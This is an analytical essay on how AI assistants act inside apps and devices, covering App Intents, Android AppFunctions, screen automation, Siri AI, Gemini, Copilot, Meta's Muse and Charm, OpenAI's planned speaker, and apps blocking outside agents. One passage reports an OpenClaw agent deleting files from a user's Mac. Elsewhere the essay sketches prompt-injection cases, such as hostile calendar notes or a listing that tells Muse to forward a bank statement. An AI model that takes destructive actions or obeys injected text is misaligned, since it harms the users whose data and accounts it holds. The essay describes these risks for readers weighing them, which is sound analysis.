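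A built-in assistant can use actions that apps declare or automate the screen, and the method affects which company has control. Suppose someone says "Move Friday's team lunch to one o'clock". The lunch is in a small developer's calendar app, and four colleagues have accepted the invitation.

### The lunch as a declared action

On an iPhone, the app's developer has to prepare for this request in advance. Apple's framework for declared actions is App Intents, which has been part of iOS since version 16. Caruana (2026), in *App Intents are how Siri AI gets things done in your apps*, describes an intent as a labelled action plus the data it needs. If people are to ask for it in their own words, the developer also fits the intent to a schema, a template that Apple has written for a common action such as drafting an email. The request then goes through four steps:

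1. Siri identifies the app. The user may not need to name the calendar if it is open on the screen, but otherwise should. The maker of the to-do app Things warns that Siri may put a task in Apple's own Reminders if the user doesn't mention Things.
2. Siri looks for the lunch in an index on the phone, where the app has listed its events. If two events match, Siri asks which one the user means.
3. Siri may ask the user to confirm the change.
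4. Siri calls the intent. The developer's own code moves the lunch, and Siri reports the result.

Apple writes the rules for the first three steps. In a talk for developers, Apple (2026) said that confirmation protects people from unintended side effects, "a known risk with Large Language Models". By default, Siri treats an app's content as private to the user and may act without asking. It is more likely to ask about an event with guests, but only if the developer has added code that marks the event as shared. Without that code, Siri could move a lunch with four other people without checking. Apple's *App Intents updates* also lists optional tools that let developers make an action reversible or clean up after the user cancels it.

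Apple also influences which app gets a request when the user doesn't name one. Apps can report to the system what people do in them, so that Siri learns, for instance, which messaging app someone uses for a particular friend. The system may ignore an app that reports too much.

An outside assistant such as ChatGPT can publish intents for Siri to call, but iOS does not let it call other apps' intents. With the user's permission, the assistant can edit the iPhone's built-in calendar. It can't reach events stored only in the small developer's app unless that developer offers a separate connection, for example through the Model Context Protocol.

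### Apple's list of actions

Apple also chooses which kinds of action have schemas. Its *App schema domains* lists 13 areas that work with Siri, including calendars, mail, messages, maps, notes and photos, but none for taxis, shopping or restaurant bookings. SiriKit, the older framework that Apple opened to developers in 2016, included ride booking. Apple began retiring SiriKit in June 2026 and gave developers two to three years to move to App Intents, according to Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026).

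Developers have had trouble finding out what happens to actions outside the list. In *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer wrote that Siri could now recognise phrases similar to those a developer had specified. Another participant disagreed, saying users still had to say the exact words. In another thread, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, Apple recommended such phrases for actions without a schema and gave a limit of ten intents per app. If that participant is right, these actions work much like Alexa's old skills.

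Apple is now loosening the rule. On November 3, 2026, it opened a preview in which developers can turn any of their intents into tools for Siri and add skills that teach Siri to combine several actions. EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026) reports that customers should get the first of these integrations within a few months. According to Caruana, Apple won't accept apps that use them into the App Store until spring 2027, so a taxi company that wants Siri to understand ordinary ride requests has to wait.

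Android's equivalent is AppFunctions, which Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025. A developer marks a function in the app's code and describes in words what it does. Android indexes the functions, and an assistant with permission can read the descriptions and call the function that fits. ArcTouch, a company that builds apps, contrasts these loose descriptions with Apple's strict vocabulary. Google's approach lets a taxi company offer its functions without waiting for Google to create a taxi category, but the model must judge what a function does and how risky it is from the developer's own description.

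AppFunctions does not by itself open Android to outside assistants. When Google introduced it, Android let only preinstalled software call other apps' functions, so a copy of ChatGPT downloaded from Google's store could not do so. In Google's main example in February 2026, its own assistant, Gemini, found pictures of a cat in the Gallery app on a phone made by its partner Samsung.

### The lunch by screen automation

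Screen automation needs nothing from the calendar's developer. Google described the method in October 2025, when it released a version of Gemini that outside developers could use to operate websites. The software runs a loop:

1. It takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and the most recent actions.
2. The model returns an action, such as a tap at a point on the screen or some text to type. It can also mark the action as one that the user should confirm.
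3. The software carries out the action.
4. It takes another screenshot and repeats the process until the task is finished.

Moving the lunch takes about six rounds: open the calendar, find Friday, open the event, choose "edit", change the time and save. Small error rates add up. If each round succeeded 98% of the time and the agent never noticed a mistake, it would complete about 89% of six-round tasks and 67% of twenty-round tasks. Real agents do better when they recognise an unexpected screen and go back, but the extra rounds make the task slower.

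Confirmation is also less certain than on the declared route. When the agent presses "save", the calendar may ask whether to notify the guests. A person would understand that this sends a message to colleagues, but no code marks the event as shared for the agent. Google's model has to recognise that the action affects other people, and whether it does depends on how Google has trained and instructed it.

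Anyone invited to the lunch may be able to write in the event's notes, and a hostile guest could use them for prompt injection. Siri can also read text that other people wrote, so declared actions don't remove this danger, but they do limit the damage. Siri can call only actions that developers have published, while an agent that taps the screen can press any button it sees.

The operating system determines whether an outside assistant can use this method at all:

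- On an iPhone it can't, because iOS does not let one app press buttons in another.
- On Android it could use the accessibility interface, which exists mainly for people with disabilities. In late 2025 Google changed its store's policy to bar apps from using that interface to plan and carry out actions on their own. A phone maker can still grant deeper access, as ZTE did for ByteDance's Doubao assistant.
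- On a Windows PC most programs can take screenshots and send clicks without asking Microsoft. A Mac requires the user's permission for both.

Agents have become much better at screen automation. On OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024), a set of 369 tasks on real computer systems, people completed about 72% and the best model at the time about 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. The tasks run on test machines where mistakes do no harm, so the score doesn't show whether a person would trust the agent with a real calendar. But weak models are no longer a good reason to expect screen automation to remain a curiosity.

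### Siri and the agreement with Google

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011. In June 2024 it promised a much more capable version, but in March 2025 it postponed the main features. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. In their joint statement (Google, 2026), Apple called Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models.

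Apple did not disclose the price of its Gemini deal with Google. The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* (2026) cites earlier reports of about $1 billion a year. Google said that it would not receive Apple users' data, according to AppleInsider (2026). The models run on Apple's devices and on its own servers, called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says these servers don't store personal data or give anyone access to it.

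So Google supplies much of the intelligence, and Apple keeps the controls described above, including the schemas, the confirmation rules and the button. The agreement shows that a company with a strong position on the phone can buy a good model from a rival, which is easier than it would be for a model company without a phone to buy that position. One drawback is that weaknesses in Gemini could carry over into Siri, and the two assistants built into nearly all smartphones outside China would then share them.

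The new assistant, Siri AI, arrived as a beta on September 14, 2026. Apple (2026) lists what it can do:

- find information in the user's messages, emails and photos
- answer questions about what is on the screen
- search the web
- take actions across apps

The new Siri needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so not every iPhone owner can use it yet. Apple also left it off iPhones in the European Union. *Why the EU won’t get iOS 27’s biggest new feature* (Pandey, 2026) links this to a dispute over the Digital Markets Act. Apple has not released the new Siri in China either, where the company is still working through regulatory requirements.

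Early tests went fairly well. David Pogue tried 125 requests on Siri AI, and *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports the results. He had earlier found that Alexa+ got about half of 135 tasks right, but the tasks were different, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. A long list of things Siri can do also gives little idea of how often it works in other companies' apps. *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* (Chawake, 2026) describes Siri drawing data from a few outside apps during testing in July, starting with car apps, but one tester couldn't reproduce this. By September, according to Apple, Siri could send WhatsApp messages and play Audible books. *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (AppleInsider, 2026) suggests that Siri's control of even Apple's own apps is incomplete.

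Apple also plans to limit how much people can use Siri AI and to charge for extra use, according to its support page. The old Siri cost little to run. A default assistant that does expensive work for hundreds of millions of people is harder to offer for free, and the limits could send heavy users to another company's app.

iPhone owners have only a partial choice of assistant. They can open ChatGPT or Claude as an app at any time, and in a June test version the Siri app opened with Siri but let people switch to ChatGPT, according to Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. On the Mac, the earlier version of Siri offered to pass some questions to ChatGPT. Now ChatGPT answers only when the user asks for it, MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026) reports. OpenAI therefore lost a prompt that had put its product in front of people who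 had not thought of it.

The iPhone's side button is harder to reassign. Apple's documentation gives developers a way to open their voice assistants from it only in Japan. Lovejoy (2026) reports in *iOS 27 code shows you may be able to replace Siri AI* that a developer found code in iOS 27 suggesting that at least some people will be able to replace Siri AI. Two-thirds of respondents to his site's 2025 poll wanted that choice, though readers who vote in an Apple news site's polls are unlikely to be typical iPhone owners. A replacement would not necessarily have access to App Intents. Caruana writes that, according to Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, Apple has discussed an app store for AI agents. Such a store would let in other companies' agents but leave Apple to approve them.

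### Gemini on Android and Samsung phones

Google has two advantages over Apple here. It makes its own model, and it has working screen automation for apps that publish no actions. In February 2026, Google announced the feature only for selected food delivery, grocery and taxi apps, areas where Apple has no schemas. An Android owner with a supported phone could therefore ask for a taxi months before Apple planned to let developers offer anything similar.

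Gemini's position depends partly on Samsung, the largest maker of Android phones. In early 2025, Samsung made a long press of the side button on its new Galaxy S25 phones open Gemini instead of its own assistant, Bixby. A year later, it added Perplexity, an AI search company, to the Galaxy S26. Perplexity got its own wake phrase, "Hey Plex", and access to Samsung apps including Notes, Calendar and Gallery. It got this access without building a phone, but it needed Samsung's agreement.

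Android owners can choose a different default assistant in the phone's settings, an option most iPhone owners don't have. The chosen assistant opens from the button and can read some of what is on the screen, but it doesn't get Gemini's ability to operate a taxi app in a virtual window. Someone who prefers ChatGPT's answers may still have to return to Gemini to complete a task in an app.

### Copilot in Windows

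Microsoft has made Copilot more prominent than almost any other company has made its assistant. It put Copilot on the Windows 11 taskbar in September 2023, and in January 2024 it announced a Copilot key for new PCs, the first big change to the Windows keyboard in nearly 30 years. In October 2025 it added the wake phrase "Hey Copilot" and began testing Copilot Actions, an agent that works with files and programs on the PC.

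Copilot Actions uses screen automation under rules that Microsoft writes. The agent works in a separate desktop session under its own account, where the user can watch it, and it starts with access to a few standard folders such as Documents and Downloads. Microsoft left the underlying feature off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. On its support page, Microsoft warned that prompt injection could make an agent steal data or install malicious software. Microsoft has also built two ways for programs to declare actions, one of its own and one that uses the Model Context Protocol.

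Early reactions to Copilot were poor. In November 2025, a reviewer for The Verge tried requests from Microsoft's advertisements and found that Copilot often misunderstood him or got the answer wrong. In March 2026, after many complaints from Windows users, Microsoft said it would remove unnecessary Copilot buttons, starting with programs such as Notepad, Photos and the Snipping Tool. It had already let people reassign the Copilot key to some other programs.

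Outside assistants are at much less of a disadvantage on a PC than on a phone. They work in any browser, and users can open OpenAI's Windows program with a keyboard shortcut. Rabbit's OS3 controls a whole computer without any special agreement with Microsoft. Copilot therefore has to compete on what it does, and surveys suggest it is competing badly. The research firm Recon Analytics found that 18.8% of paying US users of AI assistants named Copilot as their main one in July 2025, but only 11.5% did in January 2026. Among workers who had access to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, about 8% chose Copilot and 70% chose ChatGPT. These figures come from survey answers, not records of use, but the gap is too wide for faulty memories to explain.

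### How the companies count their users

The figures below come from OpenAI's announcement of a funding round, Google's and Microsoft's calls with investors, and Mark Zuckerberg's remarks at Meta's shareholder meeting. They predate Siri AI and are probably all lower than today's totals.

| Assistant | Company's figure | Who it includes | Where the assistant is built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 900 million a week (February 2026) | Users of ChatGPT | No platform of its own, though Siri can pass questions to it |
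| Gemini | More than 750 million a month (February 2026) | Users of the Gemini app, but not people who see AI answers in Google's search results | Android and most new Samsung phones |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | Users of the assistant across all Meta's apps | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger |
| Copilot | More than 150 million a month (October 2025) | Users of all Microsoft's own Copilots, including those for office work and programming | Windows, Office and the Edge browser |

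ChatGPT's lead is larger than the table suggests, because its figure is weekly and Gemini's is monthly. Weekly users are also monthly users, so ChatGPT must have had more than 900 million monthly users. Gemini had at most 750 million weekly users. Copilot's total includes products quite unlike a chatbot, such as a tool that helps programmers write code. Microsoft also announced 900 million monthly users of "AI features", a total that includes anyone who used an AI function in any of its products.

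Meta's figure of a billion monthly users is the hardest to interpret. In 2024, Meta put its assistant in the search bars of its apps, where people look for friends and old messages. Anyone who asks the assistant one question in a month counts as a user, and some of those questions were probably meant for the ordinary search.

Daily figures would be a better measure of habit, but companies rarely publish them. Google's internal figures for March 2025, disclosed at its antitrust trial the following month, showed 350 million monthly and 35 million daily users of Gemini. Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million monthly and 160 million daily users. About a tenth of Gemini's monthly users opened it on a typical day, compared with more than a quarter of ChatGPT's. Gemini has improved and grown a great deal since, so the gap may be smaller now.

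Apple has no comparable figure for Siri. It said in 2024 that people made 1.5 billion Siri requests a day, many of them presumably for timers, calls and the weather.

### Placement, quality and habit

Copilot is the clearest evidence that building an assistant into a device isn't enough to get people to use it. Microsoft said in January 2026 that Windows 11 had a billion users. Even if everyone who used any Copilot product was among them, only about 15% of people with a Copilot button on their taskbar used Copilot in a given month. Cortana had a similar history on the PC.

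Gemini's growth suggests that an assistant's quality matters more than its place on the device. Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million that October, while its place on Android phones changed little. In August, Google released a popular image editor, known as Nano Banana, which it credited with bringing in millions of new users within weeks. Many of them may have left after making one picture.

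ChatGPT had no device button or operating system of its own, but people got into the habit of using it because it arrived early and was useful. It had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, more than a year before Apple connected it to Siri. It still relied on other companies' platforms, since people reached it through browsers and, from 2023, through Apple's and Google's app stores. Those platforms were open enough for a chatbot, which needs little more than a text box and an internet connection.

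By contrast, few people would have gone looking for Meta AI in 2024, but a year later it had a billion monthly users because it was in apps they opened every day. Placement can clearly get people to try an assistant. For judging whether people then rely on it, controlled measurements of defaults are better evidence than these user totals, which mix the effects of placement, quality and price.

Another limit of the comparison matters more for agents. All four figures mostly count people who ask questions and read or look at the results, which a chatbot can provide through a website. Moving a lunch in another company's calendar app, or ordering a taxi through an app on the phone, requires access that iOS reserves for Siri and Android largely reserves for Gemini. ChatGPT could keep its 900 million users and still be unable to do tasks on their phones that a mediocre built-in assistant can do.

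That advantage is worth little until people want agents to do such things, and the handful of Uber rides booked by agents suggests that few do so far. It could become decisive if more people want this. Apple will come close to testing demand from spring 2027, when Siri can call any action that a developer publishes, on phones whose owners in many cases already use ChatGPT every day. The number of people who ask Siri to carry out those actions, and keep doing so, would be much better evidence of demand than another count of monthly users, but Apple has not said that it will publish that number.

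## Meta's Muse Charm and OpenAI's planned speaker

The 2024 devices had software that barely worked, so their failure doesn't tell us whether a good agent would have saved them. Meta has made this easier to test by releasing the agent first. Its Muse agent came out as an app in September 2026 and stayed near the top of Apple's App Store for weeks. In December Meta began selling the Muse Charm, a gadget for talking to the same agent. Buyers need the Muse app to set it up, so if they keep using the Charm, it must offer something their phones don't.

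OpenAI has far more users than Muse has probably gained in three months, and it paid nearly $6.5 billion for a hardware company. It has not yet released its speaker, and it is fighting Apple in court over how it developed the device.

### An agent with its own computer

Meta announced Muse on September 8 and opened it first to iPhone and Android users in the United States. According to Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026), Muse handles email, shopping and other jobs using Meta's own AI model, Muse Spark. Muse has a free version.

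Muse runs in a private virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one), presumably in a Meta data centre. This avoids the iPhone's ban on one app operating another, because Apple can't control what a browser does on another company's server. The phone only has to pass on the request and show the result, so Muse should be able to keep working while the user does something else.

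MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse* describes one such task, a request for an Airbnb near Mendocino, California, for eight adults from December 26 to 31. Muse opened Airbnb in its browser, entered the destination, dates and number of guests, and worked through the search much as a person would. The tester thought Muse could in theory do almost anything a person can do on a phone, but noted that a real request for a family holiday would need much more detail.

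Rabbit's R1 worked in a similar way, but it seems to have relied on prepared steps for four services. Muse can try sites that nobody has prepared it for, though it can still get stuck, and websites can block it.

Muse also acts without a direct request. It learns from a person's questions and keeps filling a feed with news that might interest them, and they can start a conversation about any item. Fried reported that Meta added live video chat, spoken conversation and an email address for each person's agent at its Connect conference on September 23. An agent with its own address could receive receipts and booking confirmations without reading its owner's inbox. But strangers could also write to it, and any message it reads could contain a prompt injection.

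Muse got an unusually warm response for a Meta AI product. Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, reported rave reviews from technology insiders, though he described Muse as a re-skinned version of OpenClaw, an agent that enthusiasts had been running on their own computers. If that is right, much of Meta's contribution was to make an existing kind of agent easy to install. That matters commercially because few people would set up an agent on a home computer, but almost anyone can download an app.

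A high App Store ranking mainly reflects how many people are downloading an app, so it is weak evidence of how many rely on it. Fried reported that shares had fallen because investors feared Muse would weaken the ties between brands and their customers, but the fall reflects only what investors expected. Uber counted four rides booked by agents in the week of Halloween, more than seven weeks after Muse came out. People may be using Muse for email and research instead, or may have tried it once out of curiosity.

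### Muse's security record

An agent that can read email and spend money can do more damage than a chatbot. The day Muse launched, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described how Summer Yue, who works at Meta, had given an OpenClaw agent access to her email. By her account, it deleted files from her Mac. That agent was running on her own computer. Muse's virtual machine should protect a user's computer from that sort of accident.

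The virtual machine keeps Muse away from other customers' data, but it does not protect the accounts that the user connects. If someone gives Muse access to an inbox and then asks it to compare holiday rentals, a dishonest listing could contain hidden instructions to forward the latest bank statement from that inbox.

The 新浪网 report on Fadell's talk mentions serious flaws that security experts found in Muse. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) links to the site's earlier report that Meta suspended sharing in Muse after sensitive documents turned up in shared chats. Sharing is riskier with an agent than with a chatbot, because a conversation can include files that the agent fetched, and the person sharing it may remember only the question and the answer. Meta had a similar problem in June 2025, when users of its Meta AI app published personal conversations in a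 public feed, apparently without realising it.

Suspending the feature was sensible, and Meta could do it for everyone at once because Muse runs on its servers. The suspension didn't help people whose documents others had already seen.

Meta's other protections rely heavily on the user. Meta says that purchases need the user's approval and that users can review and revoke Muse's access. Techlicious doubts that approval will work well, because people who use an agent to avoid busywork will tend to click through its requests. It cites Anthropic's finding that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests is more likely to miss a harmful one.

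Fried reported that Meta was working on a "confidential" virtual machine for Muse, which usually means that the processor encrypts the machine's memory so that even the company running the server can't read it. If Meta is offering this as a future option, the privacy of the present version probably depends on Meta's rules about its own access. Dellinger found this hard to accept from a company with Meta's record on personal data, and complained that a cute mascot called Jolly was helping people forget that record.

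### Buying and connecting a Charm

The Charm is a palm-sized device with a roughly two-inch touchscreen that mostly displays the owner's version of the Muse character. It has a camera on each side, microphones, speakers and a fingerprint sensor. Owners can carry it in a pocket or buy a strap and hang it from a bag. TechSpot reports that it resists dust and splashes, and that Meta quotes up to 24 hours of battery life.

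The owner presses a button on the side of the Charm and speaks. Meta says Muse can take notes in meetings, set reminders, manage a calendar, send price-drop alerts and buy things. It can also work inside services the owner has connected.

At first, customers had to order the Charm by asking Muse for one in the phone app, then review and approve the purchase. When Bell tried this, Muse first needed a payment method. This is a clever way to advertise an agent that shops. It also means the first buyers all used Muse already and had given it a way to pay before the device arrived, so their opinions will probably be more favourable than those of people who buy one in a shop. Meta's own stores were due to start selling it on December 3.

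GeekRadar's *Meta's $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026) sets out how the device gets online:

1. The owner pairs it with a phone over Bluetooth in the Meta AI app and connects it to Wi-Fi. A second app, Muse, then has to finish the job, because it holds the agent's preferences and connected services.
2. After that, the Charm uses Wi-Fi whenever it can.
3. Away from Wi-Fi, it uses its own 5G data connection from Verizon, a US mobile network.
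4. If neither works, it can connect through the owner's phone over Bluetooth.

The price includes 12 months of Verizon data from activation. Meta has not announced the price after that, and it says speeds may fall once an owner passes a monthly data limit, which it has not specified. The first year costs $299, less than a third of the $987 that Humane charged for the same period.

The Charm's Verizon connection carries only data, so the device can't make ordinary phone calls, send text messages or contact the emergency services. Humane tried to provide calls and texts through a separate phone number, which mostly confused people's friends. Meta has avoided that problem by leaving out both, but someone who goes out with only a Charm can't be reached in the usual way. Most owners will presumably still carry their phones, in which case the 5G connection adds little.

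### First impressions

In TechRadar's *I just met Meta's Muse Charm*, Lance Ulanoff called the Charm "instantly more compelling than any other AI hardware device I've ever tried". He liked its sharp, colourful screen and found the device more substantial in the hand than he had expected. The screen showed the owner's version of Muse, a tiny woman with curly blonde hair.

He was enthusiastic because the Charm was both cute and useful, and because he already had a relationship with Muse. The second reason supports Meta's decision to release the app first. Humane had to persuade people to trust an unfamiliar assistant and an unfamiliar object at the same time, whereas Ulanoff already knew what Muse could do. But he was trying a Charm that someone else had owned for a day, which is too short a time to learn whether a device is worth charging every night, and cuteness tends to wear off.

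The technology writer M.G. Siegler was less impressed with the object. In *Third Time's a Muse Charm* (2026), he wrote that a Mac, an iPhone or an Apple Watch does everything the Charm does, and does it better. He thought the watch looked rather like a Charm but was slimmer and more capable. He hadn't tested a Charm, but his point doesn't depend on how well it works, because the owner already has Muse on a phone with a much larger screen.

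So the Charm's advantage has to be that it is quicker to reach than a phone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it would be "by far the fastest way" to talk to Muse for anyone not wearing Meta's glasses. An iPhone's side button opens Siri, so the owner has to unlock the phone and find the Muse app. But newer iPhones also have an Action button that owners can set to open any app, and Android users can change which assistant the power button opens. The Charm probably saves a few seconds over a phone set up this way.

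The Muse Charm's most clearly defined use may be recording meetings, which Meta mentions in the title of its product page. Plaud has shown that people will pay for a small recorder that produces summaries, and Meta bought Limitless, which made one. But TechSpot notes that Meta has not said how long it keeps the audio, a serious omission for a device that people will use around colleagues who never agreed to Meta's terms.

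The Charm has been on sale for less than a week, so nobody can know yet how well it is selling or how many people will keep using it. The most informative figure would be the share of owners' Muse requests that still come through the Charm after a few months. If owners still like Muse but go back to using it in the phone app, a better agent will not have been enough to make the device succeed. Another test begins in December 2027, when the earliest buyers' free data runs out and they must decide whether to pay for the connection.

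### OpenAI's speaker

In 2025, OpenAI bought io Products for nearly $6.5 billion. The company's co-founders included Jony Ive, who led design at Apple for many years, and Tang Tan, who had helped design the iPhone and Apple Watch. Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. By November 2025, OpenAI had a working hardware prototype, which Sam Altman called "simple, beautiful, and playful".

OpenAI has never described the product in detail, so most details here come from Bloomberg's reporting and could change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, relays an account by people familiar with the project, who say the speaker has a camera, other sensors, and a battery so that people can carry it from room to room. It controls home appliances, plays music, answers questions and responds to messages. It also learns about its owner from personal information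 such as emails. Mechanical parts move on their own to make it seem alive. People inside OpenAI call it a computer built for AI, rather than a speaker.

By August Bloomberg had a fuller description. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) reports that the device is about the size of a hockey puck, probably made of high-quality metal, with lights that come on when it is listening. OpenAI hopes to follow it with a family of devices and eventually something that could replace the smartphone. Its first hardware on sale is a $230 keypad for controlling its programming agent, Codex.

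| | Humane Ai Pin | Muse Charm | OpenAI speaker, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $699 plus $24 a month | $299 with a year of mobile data | $300 to $400 |
| Where people use it | On their clothes | In a pocket or on a bag | Around the home |
| Display | Laser projector | Touchscreen of about 2 inches | None |
| Can people use the same assistant on a phone? | No | Yes, in the Muse app | Yes, in the ChatGPT app |

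The release date has been unclear. In February 2026 OpenAI told a court that its first device would not ship before the end of February 2027, and Bloomberg also expects it in 2027. But in April Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told the Associated Press that consumer hardware would come towards the end of the year. She may have meant an announcement, or the keypad.

The speaker's planned functions are close to those of an Echo with Alexa+, at three or four times the price of Amazon's $99.99 Echo Dot Max. OpenAI's advantage would be ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people already use and which may know a great deal about them. That may not change how people use a speaker, since Alexa's owners mostly kept to music and timers. People may talk more to a more talkative speaker, but without a screen for choosing a hotel or checking a basket, it's poorly suited to the agent tasks that need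 the most checking.

The moving parts suggest that OpenAI wants people to see the speaker as a companion as well as a tool. Friend tried to sell companionship and found only about 3,000 buyers. OpenAI is much better placed, since plenty of people already talk to ChatGPT about their lives. But it isn't clear that those people want ChatGPT to have a body.

### Apple and OpenAI in court

Apple and OpenAI became partners in 2024, when Apple let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT. On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI in a federal court in California for stealing trade secrets. It also named io Products, Tan, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI earlier in the year. The main allegations, from TechSpot's report and from ABC7's *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026), an Associated Press story, are these:

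- Liu downloaded confidential hardware files on an Apple device that Liu had kept after leaving.
- Tan told job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "Actual parts" to their interviews.
- OpenAI got one of Apple's manufacturing partners to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique by falsely suggesting that Apple had approved it.
- OpenAI did not answer when Apple raised its concerns in February.

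Apple called this an institution-wide pattern of misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was building something "entirely new and different from anything at Apple". The case has not reached trial, so all four points remain allegations.

*OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a November statement in which Apple says OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". Courts can issue such orders long before a trial to prevent harm while a case continues, and sometimes both sides agree to the terms, so the order is not a finding that OpenAI stole anything. Apple's phrase "stop using" also implies that OpenAI had been using the information, which is the point in dispute.

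In October, OpenAI made an accusation of its own, claiming that an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about its unreleased hardware to personal accounts, including device images, engineering data and supplier information. Apple said its investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information and that it had asked for more details so it could keep looking.

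On November 27 OpenAI countersued, alleging that Apple had unlawfully pressed suppliers not to work with OpenAI and had used sweeping employment restrictions to keep engineers from joining it. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Apple of creating "a situation in which it can accuse virtually any departing employee" of theft. Apple called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case. No court has ruled on these claims either.

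The claim about suppliers matters most for the question of who controls how agents reach people. Apple is a very large customer for the firms that make cameras, batteries and metal casings. If it did press them to refuse OpenAI, its power over rival assistants would extend beyond iOS and the App Store to the factories a rival needs to reach people without the iPhone. But a supplier might also turn down a newcomer on its own initiative to keep Apple happy, and that would be hard to distinguish from pressure without internal documents.

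The dispute with Apple probably did not cause the 2027 date, since OpenAI had given that date to a court in a different case five months before Apple sued. In that case, a start-up called iyO had sued OpenAI and Ive over the similarity between its name and io's. In June 2025 a judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the io name, but that ruling did not concern the device. iyO later added trade-secret claims against Tan.

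### Why a model company would want its own hardware

Meta's reasons predate AI agents. Siegler traces them through the company's attempts to stop depending on the iPhone: a Facebook phone made with HTC in 2013, the $2 billion purchase of the headset maker Oculus in 2014, a video-calling device called Portal, and more than $100 billion spent pursuing a virtual world. Meta also had a smartwatch project, but it could never have matched the Apple Watch without control of the iPhone. Migicovsky's list of what Apple denied to Pebble supports that view.

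Apple has also shown that it can hurt Meta without competing with it. In 2021 it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year. Many users welcomed the requirement, but it showed Meta that another company could change the terms of its business with a software update. Apple has affected OpenAI in a similar but milder way, since Siri on the Mac no longer suggests ChatGPT unless the user asks for it.

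Meta supplies four of the five layers from the taxi example for the Charm: the device, the agent, the model and an operating system. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Debuts Dedicated 'Charm' Device for Using Muse AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the operating system is new and that the Charm came partly from a design lab run by Alan Dye, formerly Apple's head of interface design. Meta can decide what the button does, when the microphone is on and how often Muse asks for approval, without having to satisfy Apple or Google.

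Some owners may regret that independence. On an iPhone, Apple provides the orange dot that shows when an app is using the microphone, and the settings where the owner can withdraw permission. On the Charm, Meta designs the warning light and the settings, and it also wants the data.

Siegler thinks it doesn't really matter whether the Charm sells, because he sees it as a signal of Meta's intentions. He expects a Muse watch and, at some point, a Muse phone. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, neither confirmed nor denied plans for a phone in an interview with Bloomberg's Mark Gurman. Siegler may well be right about the strategy, but by his reasoning a Charm that nobody uses would be just as good a signal as a popular one, which makes it hard to say what would count as failure. Meta's long record of expensive hardware suggests that its willingness to keep trying isn't evidence that customers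 want the devices.

Muse's own success is the better argument against the hardware. It became a hit through the App Store, on phones that Apple controls, and it gets around the limits on other apps by working in a browser on a server. ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in much the same way, without its own device. Meta and OpenAI could each lose some of that access if Apple changed its rules. For now, phones give them an enormous audience at almost no cost, without the expense of designing, making, selling and supporting a gadget.

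Neither gadget can do much about the last layer, the shops and services where an agent has to finish its work. Meta has recruited Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and Wayfair as partners for Muse, which will benefit people who only have the app as well as Charm owners. Amazon doesn't allow Muse, and it can refuse a request from a Charm as easily as one from an iPhone.

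## Apps and shops that block outside agents

Companies other than Amazon also refuse outside agents. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, persuaded a phone maker to give its agent control of the whole phone, but many of China's biggest apps blocked the agent. Perplexity won an appeal against Amazon over its shopping agent, but the judges did not require Amazon to let the agent in. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse less than two weeks after Muse launched.

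### The Doubao phone

In December 2025 ByteDance and Nubia, a brand of the phone maker ZTE, released the M153, a phone with ByteDance's AI assistant, Doubao, built into its operating system. They called it an engineering prototype and sold it for 3,499 yuan (about $500), mainly to people in the industry.

An ordinary Android app that taps on other apps takes over the screen while it works. Nubia gave Doubao system-level permission, which let it read screens and tap in the background, according to 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026).

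Owners soon reported failed logins, crashes and repeated bot checks when using WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, and Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping app. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that a WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that the phone may have set off existing security controls. That is plausible, because software that detects cheating and stolen accounts looks for automated taps.

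ByteDance switched off Doubao's control of WeChat. It also restricted the agent in financial apps, competitive games, and apps that pay people rewards for activity. Automated tapping is hardest to tell from fraud or cheating in those apps, so ByteDance in effect accepted part of the services' case for blocking outside agents.

### ByteDance asks first

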